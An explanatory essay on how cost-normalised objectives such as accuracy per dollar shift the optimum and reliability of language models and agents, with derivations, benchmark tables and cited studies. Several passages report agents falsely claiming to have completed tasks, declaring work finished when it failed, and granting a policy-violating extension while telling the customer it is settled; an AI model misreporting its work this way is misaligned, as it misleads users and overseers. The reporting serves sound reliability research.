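# How cost-normalised objectives shift the optimum and reliability of learned systems

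## What a cost-normalised objective is and what reliability means

A cost-normalised objective divides how well a system performs by the resources it spends, as in accuracy per dollar, reward per token or accuracy per watt. Engineers use these objectives to compare, tune and train machine-learning systems, especially language models, which produce text in small units called tokens and whose providers usually charge by the token. A larger model, longer reasoning or a second attempt will often raise the success rate, but each costs more money. Engineers therefore need a rule for weighing performance against expense, and dividing one by the other is about the simplest.

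The *score* of a system is its measured benefit, here mostly the probability p that it succeeds at a task. Its *cost* c is what one attempt uses in money, tokens, time, power or energy. The *ratio objective* is p/c.

Two hypothetical systems do the same job. System A costs $0.01 per attempt and succeeds 70% of the time, while System B costs $0.10 and succeeds 95% of the time. A gives 70 successes per dollar and B gives 9.5, so a buyer who maximises successes per dollar chooses A, while one who maximises the success rate chooses B.

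### The ratio and its alternatives

| Objective | Rule | Choice between A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Score alone | highest p | B |
| Ratio | highest p/c | A |
| Net value | highest V·p − c, where V is the money value of one success | A if V is below $0.36, B if V is above it |
| Constraint (budget) | highest p among systems within a cost limit | A at a limit of $0.05, B at $0.10 or more |
| Constraint (floor) | lowest c among systems that reach a minimum score | A at a floor of 60%, B at a floor of 90% |

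B costs $0.09 more per attempt than the other system and produces 0.25 more successes per attempt, so each extra success costs $0.36.

Calculating net value requires an estimate of V. Ranking systems by the ratio does not, because V would multiply every system's ratio by the same amount and leave their order unchanged. Much of the ratio's appeal is that two departments that disagree about what a correct answer is worth can still agree on a table of successes per dollar. But a ranking that ignores V can lead to bad choices. If a success is worth $1,000, a buyer who picks A gives up about $250 of expected value per attempt to save nine cents. If a success is worth one cent, A still ranks first even though it loses money on every attempt.

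The probability of success cannot rise above 1, while the cost can keep falling. Even a system that never failed would have a worse ratio than A if it cost more than about 1.43 cents per attempt.

This form of net value is also incomplete, because it treats a failure as only the absence of a success. A wrong refund or a deleted file does damage beyond the cost of the attempt, so the objective needs another term for that loss.

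Unlike all of these, a constraint does not let a low cost make up for a low score. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) recommends something close to this for agents, which are language models that act through software tools. An organisation could require minimum levels of consistency and safety before an agent moves from a sandboxed pilot into production, much as aircraft systems need certification before they enter service. The paper also excludes safety violations from its overall reliability average and treats any deterioration in safety as a hard constraint, because an average can hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%.

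### The Pareto frontier

A system lies on the Pareto frontier if no other system on the list has a higher score without costing more. A and B both lie on it, since B has the higher score but costs more. Ties aside, every objective in the table leads to a system on the frontier. In the case of the ratio, this is because a rival with a higher score and no higher cost would also have a higher ratio. A buyer who follows the ratio will therefore not choose a wasteful system, but may choose one with the wrong trade-off between score and cost.

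People blur this distinction in practice. Mehta (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, ran six agents on 300 business tasks. Four of them form the frontier of accuracy and cost:

- Domain-Tuned, 70.3% at $0.27 per task
- Plan-Execute, 71.9% at $1.24
- ReAct-GPT4, 72.3% at $2.87
- Reflexion, 74.1% at $5.12

Mehta lists three agents as Pareto-optimal, including ReAct-GPT-o3, which scores 68.7% at $0.31. But Domain-Tuned is both cheaper and more accurate, so ReAct-GPT-o3 is dominated. Mehta also calls Reflexion dominated because Plan-Execute comes close to its accuracy at roughly a quarter of the cost. That may well be a good reason to choose Plan-Execute, but Reflexion is still two points more accurate, so Plan-Execute does not dominate it. The choice between them depends on how much those two points are worth, which the frontier does not determine.

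### Ranking, tuning and training

The same formula can do three quite different jobs.

A buyer who *ranks* finished systems chooses one of them without changing any. System A succeeds 70% of the time whether or not anyone computes its ratio, and a buyer who can see the score and the cost in separate columns can overrule the ranking.

An engineer who *tunes* a system leaves the model's weights (the numbers set by training) unchanged and chooses a configuration around them: how many tokens the model may use, how many attempts take part in a vote, which questions go to a cheaper model. The candidates now include settings that nobody listed in advance. Suppose halving A's token limit brought its cost to $0.005 and its success rate to 40%. That configuration gives 80 successes per dollar, so an automatic search that maximises this ratio would rank it above A, and the engineer may see only the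 top-ranked configuration.

When a developer *trains* a model, the objective becomes a reward, and training shifts the weights so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more frequent. The objective here selects a way of behaving across every input the model will later receive. Nobody can inspect the alternatives afterwards, because the models that a different reward would have produced were never built.

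*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of training on the score alone. Its simulated workplace, Thinkingbox, has 507 test tasks such as refunds, booking changes and insurance claims. A run gets a reward of 1 if the final state of the records passes every automatic check, and 0 otherwise, however many tokens it uses. This training raised the single-attempt success rate of the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B from 51.7% to 60.8%. A run that double-checks the customer's eligibility gets the same reward as one that skips the check, as long as both end correctly. With a length penalty, a term that lowers the reward for longer responses, the run that skipped the check would get a higher reward.

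### Reliability

Engineers use *reliability* to mean several things. Rabanser and colleagues borrow from aviation and nuclear power and split it into consistency across runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failure, and safety, meaning bounded harm when failures happen. They want measures that do not depend on accuracy, so a task that an agent fails every time counts as perfectly consistent. This is useful for studying consistency by itself, but a buyer wants consistent success, so the three quantities below are all based on success and failure.

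**Single-attempt success** is the probability that one try succeeds, averaged over tasks. Benchmarks call it pass@1, and it is the score p in the running example. The average can hide large differences between tasks. In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) describe an agent that succeeds 20% of the time on one task and 80% of the time on another. The first task makes up three-quarters of the work, so the agent's mean success rate is 35%, which is far from its rate on either task. The estimate is also often imprecise. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports that many papers give only pass@1, too often from a single run.

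**All-k success** is the share of tasks on which a system succeeds in every one of k runs. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced it, written pass^k, for simulated customer service, where the same request recurs and should get the same correct treatment each time. If a task has success probability q and the runs are independent, all k succeed with probability q^k. With s successes in n runs, the paper's estimate for the task is C(s,k)/C(n,k), where C(n,k) is the number of ways to pick k runs from n.

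The mean success rate does not determine the share of tasks that a system solves eight times out of eight. If A has the same 70% chance on every task, it succeeds all eight times on 5.8% of tasks. If it always solves seven tasks in ten and never solves the other three, it does so on 70%. The corresponding range for B is 66.3% to 95%. The ranges overlap, so A could in principle be the more repeatable of the two.

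Something like this happens with real models. Li and colleagues ran each of 18 models 20 times on every Thinkingbox task. The middle column here comes from their counts of tasks each model passed in all 20 runs.

| Model | Single attempt | All 20 attempts | At least one of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 79.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 25.2% | 91.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 45.6% | 71.0% |
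| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 13.4% | 93.9% |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 are level on single attempts, within the margin of error. Yet Claude Opus 5 passed nearly twice as many tasks every time, and it also failed 106 tasks every time, against 45 for GPT-5.4. Its failures sit on particular tasks, while those of GPT-5.4 are spread about. GPT-6 Astra trails GPT-5.4 by seven points on single attempts and leads it by twenty on repeated ones. (Li and colleagues print 30.6% for GPT-5.4 in the middle column, because they raise each task's observed success rate to the twentieth power, so that 19 successes out of 20 still earn partial credit. Their printed figure for Claude Opus 5 equals the plain count, so the counts are the safer comparison.)

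The last column is a different measure, and its name causes confusion. In work on code generation, *pass@k* means the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which is 1 − (1 − q)^k. This is useful when unit tests can identify a successful attempt. Mehta uses pass@k to mean k successes in a row, and asks for a "pass@8" of at least 80% in mission-critical work. If every task is equally hard for A, its pass@8 is 99.99% under the code-generation definition and 5.8% under Mehta's. Readers of a vendor's table therefore need to check which definition of "pass@8" it uses.

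**The rarity of unnoticed errors** depends on how often a system fails and how many of its failures are caught. If u is the share of failures that neither a person nor a program catches before somebody acts on the result, unnoticed errors make up (1 − p)·u of all attempts. If half of all failures go unnoticed, A leaves 15 unnoticed errors per 100 attempts and B leaves 2.5. With a test suite that catches 95% of its failures, A leaves 1.5, fewer than B without the tests.

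So u depends as much on the surroundings as on the system, and the evidence mostly supports this. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), software-engineering agents overlooked their own mistakes in 76% of cases but still solved 72% of tasks, because a failing test or an error message exposed the mistakes they had missed. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) checked 1,730 failed customer-service conversations for cases where the agent falsely claimed to have completed an action. These made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 47% in the retail tasks, but only 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer can check the state independently. The telecom tasks differ in other ways too, and Advani says that isolating the cause would require more environments of this kind.

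Failures are hard to notice when nothing checks the result. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), agents treated a tool's result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an explicit error, and in 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also raised a problem in 26.8% of trials in which the call had succeeded. Li and colleagues found that 81% of 79,853 failed runs had ended normally after at least one action that changed a record. Someone who saw only the conversation and the tool calls would have thought most of the failed runs had completed the task.

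Users do not reliably signal when a system fails. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, had an AI model label 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, and in 79% of those with a failure the user gave no overt sign of a problem. This figure probably overstates how often users miss failures, because a user who says nothing may still have noticed, and in 63% of the conversations the user wrote only one message and so had no chance to complain. Among the longer conversations the share falls to 50%, so counting complaints as a measure of quality would still miss many failures.

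How much this matters depends on whether someone checks the system's output before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues remark that an agent which succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. A succeeds on well under 90% of tasks and fails six times as often as B, yet it scores much better on the ratio because its price is a tenth of B's. Choosing A may therefore be a mistake when no one checks its work.

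## Where a ratio has its maximum

System B succeeds 95% of the time at ten cents, and it loses on the ratio to System A, which succeeds 70% of the time at one cent. The general rule behind this takes one line of algebra. Write s₁ and c₁ for the score and cost of the cheaper of two systems, and s₂ and c₂ for those of the dearer one. The dearer system has the higher ratio when s₂/c₂ > s₁/c₁, which rearranges to

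s₂/s₁ > c₂/c₁.

The more expensive system has the higher ratio of score to cost only if its score is higher by a larger factor than its cost is. B costs ten times as much as A but succeeds only 1.36 times as often, so A has the higher ratio.

The more reliable the cheap system already is, the less extra a more reliable system can cost and still have a higher ratio. If the cheap system succeeds 90% of the time, the alternative must cost less than about 11% more, and at 99% the limit is about 1%. Suppose a developer cuts the failure rate from 10% to 1% by spending 15% more per attempt. The score rises by 10% and the cost by 15%, so the ratio falls even though 90% of the failures are gone. Savings are much easier to justify. A version of B at half the price would have a higher ratio than B even if it succeeded only 48% of the time.

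### The elasticity condition

Often the cost can take any value in a range, as when an engineer sets a token limit. Let s(c) be the score that a system reaches at cost c, and s′(c) the slope of that curve. The derivative of s(c)/c is (c·s′(c) − s(c))/c², which is zero when

c·s′(c)/s(c) = 1.

The left-hand side is the *elasticity* of the score, the percentage by which the score rises when the cost rises by one per cent. Increasing the cost raises the ratio where the elasticity is above 1 and lowers it where the elasticity is below 1. A maximum inside the range therefore lies where the elasticity falls from above 1 to below 1. If this happens at several points, the engineer has to compare the ratio at each of them and at both ends of the range.

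On a graph of score against cost, the ratio at any point on the curve is the slope of the line from the origin to that point. The ratio is highest where this line is steepest, which is where it is tangent to the curve.

Economists will recognise the same condition in the inverted ratio. The average cost of a success is c/s, and the cost of one more success is 1/s′. The average is lowest where the two are equal, because a success that costs more than the average raises it. The condition compares only these two costs and ignores what a success is worth. Paying slightly more than the average for the next success therefore lowers s/c, even if that success is worth a thousand times its price.

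Many score curves have diminishing returns from the start: each extra dollar raises the score by less than the one before. If such a curve also begins at zero, its elasticity is below 1 everywhere and the ratio is highest at the smallest possible spending. The maximum can lie elsewhere only if the curve rises slowly at first or each attempt has a fixed cost.

### A curve with a slow start

Some tasks need a minimum of work before anything succeeds at all. A simple curve for this is

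s = cⁿ/(cⁿ + hⁿ),

where h is the cost at which half of attempts succeed and n is the steepness of the rise. Taking logarithms gives log s = n·log c − log(cⁿ + hⁿ), and differentiating with respect to log c gives the elasticity, n(1 − s). It equals 1 when

s = 1 − 1/n.

| Steepness n | Success at the ratio's maximum | Cost there | Cost of 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 1.00h | 9.95h |
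| 4 | 75% | 1.32h | 3.15h |
| 10 | 90% | 1.25h | 1.58h |

The success rate at the maximum does not depend on h. If a task becomes ten times as expensive, an engineer who maximises the ratio spends ten times as much and accepts the same failure rate. That rate depends only on the steepness, which describes how the system responds to spending and is unrelated to how much harm a failure does.

With n = 2, the ratio is highest at a 50% success rate. Some buyers would accept that, because 99% success would cost about ten times as much. With n = 10, the maximum is at 90%, which is harder to defend. Going from 90% to 99% costs 27% more per attempt and removes nine-tenths of the failures, but it worsens the ratio because the cost per success rises by about 16%.

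### Diminishing returns and overhead

The second curve has diminishing returns throughout:

s = 1 − e^(−c).

If every small unit of effort in a search has the same chance of finding the answer, the success rate is 1 − e^(−c), where c is cost measured in units of the spending that gives 63% success. The elasticity of success with respect to cost is c/(e^c − 1), which is below 1 at any positive cost, so the ratio of success to cost keeps rising as spending falls towards zero. The ratio is about three times as high when spending is low enough that the system succeeds 1% of the time as when the same system succeeds 95% of the time.

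Real attempts usually carry some overhead, such as a person who reads the result or a long set of instructions that the model processes every time. Call it c₀. The ratio becomes (1 − e^(−c))/(c₀ + c), and setting its derivative to zero gives

c₀ = e^c − 1 − c.

| Overhead c₀ | Spending c at the maximum | Success there |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.42 | 34% |
| 1 | 1.15 | 68% |
| 10 | 2.61 | 93% |

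For any curve or list of systems, increasing the overhead c₀ can never lower the success rate s at the ratio's maximum. Overhead adds c₀/s to the cost per success, and this addition is largest for systems that seldom succeed.

An overhead of H dollars per attempt can also reverse the choice between A and B. B has the higher ratio when 0.95/(0.10 + H) > 0.70/(0.01 + H), which means when H is above about $0.24. An employee on $30 an hour who spends thirty seconds on each result costs $0.25, so a buyer who counts that time will choose B instead of A.

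### The value of a success at which the ratio is right

The system that maximises the ratio also maximises net value, V·s − c, at one particular value V of a success. This holds for any set of systems, and the proof does not require a smooth curve or diminishing returns.

Suppose that system X has the highest ratio on the list, with score s* above zero and cost c*. Its cost per success, k = c*/s*, is then the lowest on the list. Every other system has a cost per success of at least k, so c ≥ k·s, and therefore

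k·s − c ≤ 0.

For X this expression is zero, so X maximises k·s − c, the net value when a success is worth k. The ratio's maximum is therefore the best choice for a buyer who values a success at exactly the lowest cost at which anyone can produce one. That buyer breaks even, and would do equally well by not running the system.

Now suppose that a success is worth more than this, V > k, and let system Y maximise net value at V. Since Y is at least as good as X at V, and X is at least as good as Y at k,

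V·s_Y − c_Y ≥ V·s* − c*, and k·s* − c* ≥ k·s_Y − c_Y.

Adding the two inequalities cancels the costs and leaves (V − k)(s_Y − s*) ≥ 0. Because V is larger than k, Y must succeed at least as often as X. The second inequality then gives c_Y − c* ≥ k(s_Y − s*), so Y also costs at least as much.

If a success is worth less than k, every system loses money and the best choice is to run none of them. When a task can be done at a profit, the system with the highest ratio is therefore either the best choice or a cheaper one that fails too often. This applies only to success on a single attempt. A system with a higher average success rate can still succeed every time on a smaller share of tasks, as the comparison of GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra showed. If each failure also causes a fixed loss, this has the same effect as raising V by that loss.

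For A, k is $0.01/0.70, or 1.4 cents. B becomes the better choice only at 36 cents, so choosing by the ratio still gives the right system between those two values.

The curves show how wide the gap can get. Suppose a success is worth 100 units of cost on either curve, where the unit on the first curve is h.

| Curve | Break-even value k | Success at the ratio's maximum | Success at the net-value maximum |
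|---|---|---|---|
| Slow start, n = 2 | 2.0 | 50% | 97% |
| Slow start, n = 10 | 1.4 | 90% | 99.8% |
| Diminishing returns, overhead 0.1 | 1.5 | 34% | 99% |
| Diminishing returns, overhead 1 | 3.1 | 68% | 99% |
| Diminishing returns, overhead 10 | 13.6 | 93% | 99% |

On the second curve, success at the net-value maximum is 1 − 1/V regardless of the overhead, because an attempt incurs the same overhead however hard the system works. Success at the ratio's maximum on the same curve is 1 − 1/k, and overhead increases it only by raising k towards V.

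For example, among Mehta's agents, Domain-Tuned has the lowest cost per success, about 38 cents. Plan-Execute costs $0.97 more per task and succeeds on 1.6 more tasks in every hundred, which is about $61 for each extra success. Moving from Plan-Execute to Reflexion costs about $176 for each extra success. Domain-Tuned therefore has the highest net value when a success is worth between $0.38 and $61, Plan-Execute between $61 and $176, and Reflexion above $176. A buyer who maximises the ratio chooses Domain-Tuned in every case. ReAct-GPT4 is on the Pareto frontier but is not the best choice at any V. With only 300 tasks, differences of one or two percentage points could easily be chance, so these thresholds are rough, but both are more than a hundred times the 38 cents at which maximising the ratio is certain to pick the best agent.

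### Dinkelbach's method

Mathematicians have known the first half of this result since the 1960s. Dinkelbach's *On Nonlinear Fractional Programming* (1967) builds on a theorem Jagannathan published the year before, and uses the result to find the maximum of a ratio without maximising the ratio directly. *Algorithms for Quadratic Fractional Programming Problems* (Ibaraki, Ishii and colleagues, 1976) states it compactly: the maximum of f/g equals ξ₀ if and only if the maximum of f − ξ₀·g is zero. If f is the score and g is the cost, ξ₀ is the highest attainable number of successes per dollar, or 1/k. Dividing k·s − c by k gives the same expression, so this differs from the break-even result only in that the price multiplies the cost instead of the success.

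The best ratio is unknown at the start, so the method approaches it in rounds:

1. Take the ratio ρ of any system on the list.
2. Find the system that maximises s − ρ·c.
3. If that maximum is zero, stop, because ρ is the best ratio. Otherwise set ρ to the new system's ratio and go back to step 2.

This example starts from B and also includes A and a version of A with half the token limit. That version succeeds 40% of the time and costs half a cent.

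| Round | ρ (successes per dollar) | B | A | A, half limit | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5 | 0 | 0.605 | 0.353 | A |
| 2 | 70 | −6.05 | 0 | 0.05 | A, half limit |
| 3 | 80 | −7.05 | −0.10 | 0 | A, half limit (stop) |

Each ρ values a success at 1/ρ dollars. The algorithm lowers this value until the best available system only just covers its cost. Over the three rounds the value falls from 10.5 cents to 1.4 and then to 1.25. The system with the highest result is A in the first round, with 70% success, and A at half the limit in the other two, with 40%. The second half of the break-even result implies that the success rate of the system with the highest result cannot rise from one round to the next.

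The method is fast because it is a form of Newton's method for finding where a function equals zero. Let F(ρ) be the largest value of s − ρ·c on the list. F falls as ρ rises, and its slope is minus the cost of the currently leading system. Newton's rule moves ρ to ρ + F(ρ)/c, which equals the leading system's ratio, s/c, because F(ρ) = s − ρ·c. *Accelerated Dinkelbach method* (2025) credits Isbell and Marlow with the first use of the scheme, for linear functions, in a 1956 paper on attrition games. Schaible's *Fractional Programming. II, On Dinkelbach's Algorithm* (1976) shows that it converges superlinearly, meaning that the error shrinks by a growing factor in each round. Near the solution, convergence is often quadratic, meaning that the number of correct digits roughly doubles each round. Bisection, which halves an interval each time, can also find the zero, but *Distributed Adaptive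 Signal Fusion for Fractional Programs* (2023) cites earlier work in which Newton's rule was faster. The method is still used, for example in *QUBO-Based Calibration for Regression Trees* (2026), to minimise a fraction.

Step 2 is an ordinary net-value problem, so an engineer who can solve it for a few values of V can also maximise the ratio. The engineer could just as well stop at the V that applies to the task.

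### Average reward over time

The same mathematics applies to a *semi-Markov decision process*, in which a learning system moves between states and each action brings a reward and has a duration or some other cost. If the process keeps returning to a certain state, the long-run average reward per unit of cost equals the expected reward between consecutive visits to that state divided by the expected cost between them.

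*Optimal Nudging* (Uribe Muriel, Lozano and Anderson, 2015) illustrates this with a game that pays $1 for a win and takes $1 for a loss. One strategy always wins but needs 100 moves, so it earns one cent per move. Another needs only 10 moves and wins 60% of its games, so it averages 20 cents per game, or two cents per move. Over a day of continuous play, the faster strategy earns twice as much, but someone who will play only once should take the certain win. The paper adds that the strategy with the best average need not have the highest value or the lowest cost, since it optimises only the ratio between them.

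Their algorithm holds ρ fixed and gives the learner a reward of r − ρ·k for each action, where r is the action's payoff and k is its cost, so ρ sets a penalty on every action. Any standard reinforcement-learning method can solve that problem. The algorithm then updates ρ and repeats until the best strategy has a value of zero from the starting state. They tried it on a queue for ten servers, where customers worth 8, 4, 2 or 1 arrive at random and the learner accepts or rejects each one. A learner that maximised only its immediate reward would accept everyone, but an occupied server may then be unavailable when a customer worth 8 arrives. The learned strategy differed from the best one in a single state, so a system can come very close to the maximum of a ratio by trial and error in a small problem of this kind.

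Psychologists have asked whether people also maximise a ratio of this kind. Bogacz, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*, analysed tasks in which a person watches a noisy display and picks one of two answers. In their model, evidence accumulates until it reaches a threshold, and a higher threshold gives slower but more accurate answers. One threshold maximises the *reward rate*, which is the share of correct answers divided by the average time per trial. The delay before the next trial acts as overhead, so the best threshold rises with it. In the model, quadrupling a total delay at which the best error rate is 18% lowers that rate to about 5%. Bogacz, Hu and colleagues (2010), in *Do humans produce the speed–accuracy trade-off that maximizes reward rate?*, tested people against this optimum. Twenty people judged which way dots were moving, and another sixty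 judged whether asterisks filled more or less than half of a grid, for one cent per correct answer in blocks of fixed duration. As the model predicts, people answered more slowly and made fewer errors when delays were longer. But on average they were slower and more accurate than the optimum, and only the 30–50% who earned the most matched it. The others may have cared about accuracy for its own sake, or may have been allowing for their own misjudgement of time. According to *Optimal or not; depends on the task*, people in an experiment by Simen and colleagues came close to the optimum when delays were long, but were still a little too cautious.

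### Constants in the score

Adding the same amount m to every score does not change the ranking by score or by net value. It can change the ranking by ratio, because (s + m)/c = s/c + m/c, and the size of m/c grows as the cost falls. A positive m can only move the maximum towards cheaper systems, and a negative m can only move it towards more expensive ones.

Multiple-choice tests contain such a constant. With four options, a blind guess scores 25% at no cost, so its ratio is infinite. Even if generating the guess cost a hundredth of a cent, it would yield 2,500 correct answers per dollar, against 70 for System A. The effect is less obvious among serious candidates. Suppose one model scores 30% at one cent per question and another scores 60% at four cents. The first gives 30 correct answers per dollar and the second gives 15. Subtracting the 25% that guessing would earn leaves scores of 5%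 and 35%, or 5 and 8.75 correct answers per dollar above chance, so the second model now has the higher ratio.

Similarly, some of the first twenty participants in the asterisk experiment held a button down through whole blocks, so they answered instantly and had an error rate near 50%. The researchers then required everyone else to release both buttons before each trial. In the model, guessing immediately is the best strategy if the display is noisy enough.

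The zero point also matters in the game. If a win pays $1 and a loss pays nothing, the fast strategy earns six cents per move and the careful one still earns one cent. The fast strategy's advantage grows from twofold to sixfold, even though neither strategy has changed and a win is still better than a loss. Dividing by cost therefore requires first deciding what counts as a score of zero, and the natural choice is whatever would happen if nobody ran the system.

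### Exponents

An objective of the form sᵃ/cᵇ gives the score and the cost different weights. Its logarithm is a·log s − b·log c, so the maximum lies where the elasticity of s with respect to c equals b/a instead of 1. Raising a moves the maximum further into diminishing returns. On the slow-start curve, the success rate at the maximum becomes 1 − b/(a·n), so changing the objective from s/c to s²/c raises it from 50% to 75% for n = 2, and from 90% to 95% for n = 10. On the diminishing-returns curve without overhead, the same change moves the optimum from zero spending to 72% success.

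Under the ratio sᵃ/cᵇ, the more expensive of two systems scores higher if (s₂/s₁)ᵃ > (c₂/c₁)ᵇ. B overtakes A once a/b exceeds about 7.5, so A still scores higher on s⁷/c, but B does on s⁸/c. If all tasks are equally hard, s⁸ is the probability of eight successes in a row, which is a reason to use that exponent. Without such a reason, choosing an exponent is an indirect way to set the value of reliability, and a buyer who can put a figure on that value would do better to use V.

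A change in the scale of the score can have a larger effect than an exponent. Engineers sometimes count reliability in "nines", so that 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three. On the curve s = 1 − e^(−c), the number of nines is proportional to c. Without overhead, nines per dollar are therefore constant. With any overhead, they increase with spending and approach a limit without reaching it, so the ratio has no maximum at any finite cost. For the same system without overhead, the success rate per dollar is highest as spending approaches zero. Anyone who reports the maximum of a ratio therefore also has to report the scale of the score.

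### When the maximum does not shift

The ratio and the score give the same ranking when every candidate costs the same per attempt, because dividing all the scores by the same number doesn't change their order. A team comparing versions of a prompt at equal cost per attempt can therefore use either. Small differences in cost do little harm. If no candidate costs over 5% more than another, a system with a 95% success rate can rank below another on the ratio only if the other's success rate is above about 90%.

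The ratio is also harmless when one candidate has both the highest score and the lowest cost. That candidate is the best choice by score, by the ratio, by net value at any V, and under any budget or floor that at least one candidate meets. Between Mehta's Domain-Tuned and ReAct-GPT-o3 agents, for example, one has both the higher score and the lower cost.

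## Deciding whether a ratio fits the decision

In most real choices the more reliable system also costs more, and the ratio and the score then point to different systems. Four questions about the job settle whether a buyer can safely maximise the ratio:

1. Will the money run out before the tasks do, or is there a fixed list of tasks?
2. Does anyone notice a failure before acting on the result?
3. Can the buyer try a failed task again, and is the second attempt as likely to succeed as the first?
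4. What does an unnoticed error cost?

An early answer can make a later question unnecessary. A buyer who catches every failure, for example, never reaches the fourth.

### A fixed budget or a fixed list

Suppose a company has $1,000 and more tasks than it can pay for, such as searches through an enormous archive. At a cost of c dollars per attempt, it can afford 1,000/c attempts. If a share p of them succeed, it gets 1,000·p/c successes. This is the budget times the ratio p/c, so the system with the highest ratio produces the most successes. System A produces 70,000 successes and 30,000 failures, while System B produces 9,500 successes and 500 failures. The company should count successes alone only if a failure does no harm.

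Most work arrives as a list, such as this month's 10,000 insurance claims. Running A on all of them costs $100 and completes 7,000, while running B costs $1,000 and completes 9,500. If the company has $1,000 and runs A, spending the remaining $900 on A completes no more claims unless the company can find the failed ones and repeat them.

With $500 and one attempt per claim, the company can complete the most claims, about 8,111, by giving 5,556 to A and 4,444 to B. Each success beyond the first 7,000 again costs 36 cents, and with a fixed list of claims, the company has to decide whether an extra success is worth that much.

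### Whether anyone notices a failure

In Thinkingbox, Li and colleagues give an example of a failure that can pass for a success. An insurance customer who is seven days late with a $210 payment asks for an extension. The agent looks up her history, which lists two extensions in the past twelve months, the most her customer tier allows. The agent grants a third and tells her the matter is settled. Every tool call worked. Someone would have to compare the decision with the company's policy to catch the error, and a company that does this for every request has to pay for it.

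An agent's own report that it has finished is a poor substitute for checking the work. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li et al., 2026) tested 15 models on 77 long technical tasks, with up to three hours for each. Whenever an agent claimed to have finished, a program checked the work and sent the agent back if it was wrong. Runs that never passed produced 92% of these claims. That figure exaggerates how misleading a single claim is, because one failed run can include many claims. GPT-6 Astra, for example, made an average of 24 per unsolved run. But its median first claim came after seven minutes, while the tasks it solved took a median of 24 minutes. Without the checking program, a buyer who trusted the first claim would often have stopped too early.

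### Retrying until success

If the buyer notices every failure and can try again, the ratio becomes the right objective even for a fixed list. Let R be the probability that one attempt succeeds, C its expected cost and N the expected number of attempts until the first success. The first attempt always takes place, and with probability 1 − R it leaves the buyer back at the start. Therefore

N = 1 + (1 − R)·N,

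which gives N = 1/R. The expected total cost is C/R, which is the cost per success. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, built a framework for comparing language models on this quantity.

Under these conditions, A costs 1.4 cents per success and B costs 10.5 cents. The buyer doesn't lose any reliability by choosing A. A succeeds within three attempts 97.3% of the time, which is more often than B succeeds in one, and the buyer can keep retrying A if the first three attempts fail.

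The derivation depends on several assumptions, and each can fail.

The ratio leaves out the cost of checking and treats every check as correct. A needs 1.43 attempts per success on average and B needs 1.05, so a buyer of A pays for more checks. If each check costs more than about $0.24, the extra checks outweigh A's lower price and B costs less per success.

**A failed attempt does no harm.** The buyer can throw away a wrong answer to a maths problem, but the insurer in the Thinkingbox example has already promised the customer an extension. A has 0.43 failures per success and B has 0.05, so B also has the lower cost per success if undoing each failure costs more than about $0.24.

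A ratio may not fit a decision that has a deadline. Tencent's model hy4 ranked fourth by number of terminal tasks solved, but it took a median of two hours to solve one. According to Li and colleagues, a one-hour limit would have moved it to ninth.

**Every retry has the same chance of success.** This is the most doubtful assumption when tasks differ in difficulty. The expected cost of finishing a randomly chosen task is C times the average of 1/R, which is at least C divided by the average R. Suppose A succeeds 95% of the time on half its tasks and 45% of the time on the others. Its average success rate is still 70%, but it now needs 1.64 attempts per task on average instead of 1.43. If A can never solve some tasks, the retries on those tasks never end.

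Real models have such tasks, or something close to them. If all Thinkingbox tasks were equally hard for Claude Opus 5, it would solve 89% of them at least once in two attempts, but it solved only 79.1% even with twenty. Where retries are cheap and something checks the results, Kimi-K3 may well be the better buy, because its failures are spread more evenly across tasks.

Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, call the derivation flawed for this reason. They argue that attempts are independent trials with the model's average accuracy only if each attempt uses a newly drawn question. This is a good objection to any cost per success computed from average accuracy. It is weaker against Erol and colleagues, who estimate R separately for each problem and treat the cost as infinite where R is zero. They then need a way to average costs across problems when some of those costs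 are infinite.

### Cost per success with a human fallback

Erol and colleagues solve this by letting a human expert take over. For each problem, they take the lower of the model's cost per success and the expert's fee, and average these over the dataset. They estimate the fee at up to 2 cents for adding two-digit numbers, $20 for a problem from AIME 2024 (a mathematics contest) and $58 for a question from GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science). The other three datasets cover school arithmetic, competition mathematics and questions that test for social bias.

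They tested ten models released between May 2024 and January 2025 on up to 128 problems per dataset, with eight attempts per problem. These are some of the results for AIME 2024. The fourth column is the average cost divided by the average accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy | Cost per attempt | Cost ÷ accuracy | With human fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.5% | $0.0002 | $0.002 | $15.33 |
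| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 15.8% | $0.0075 | $0.05 | $14.67 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60.8% | $0.04 | $0.07 | $3.41 |
| o1 | 72.5% | $0.52 | $0.72 | $2.85 |
| o3-mini | 77.1% | $0.02 | $0.03 | $2.03 |

With the fallback, the models with the lowest figures are all reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. o3-mini's figure is $2.03, but it costs only a few cents per success on the problems it can solve. Nearly all of the $2.03 is the expert's fee for the tenth of the problems that o3-mini failed in all eight attempts. Without the fallback, the cheapest model on the list is Llama-3.1-8B, which gets seven out of eight problems wrong.

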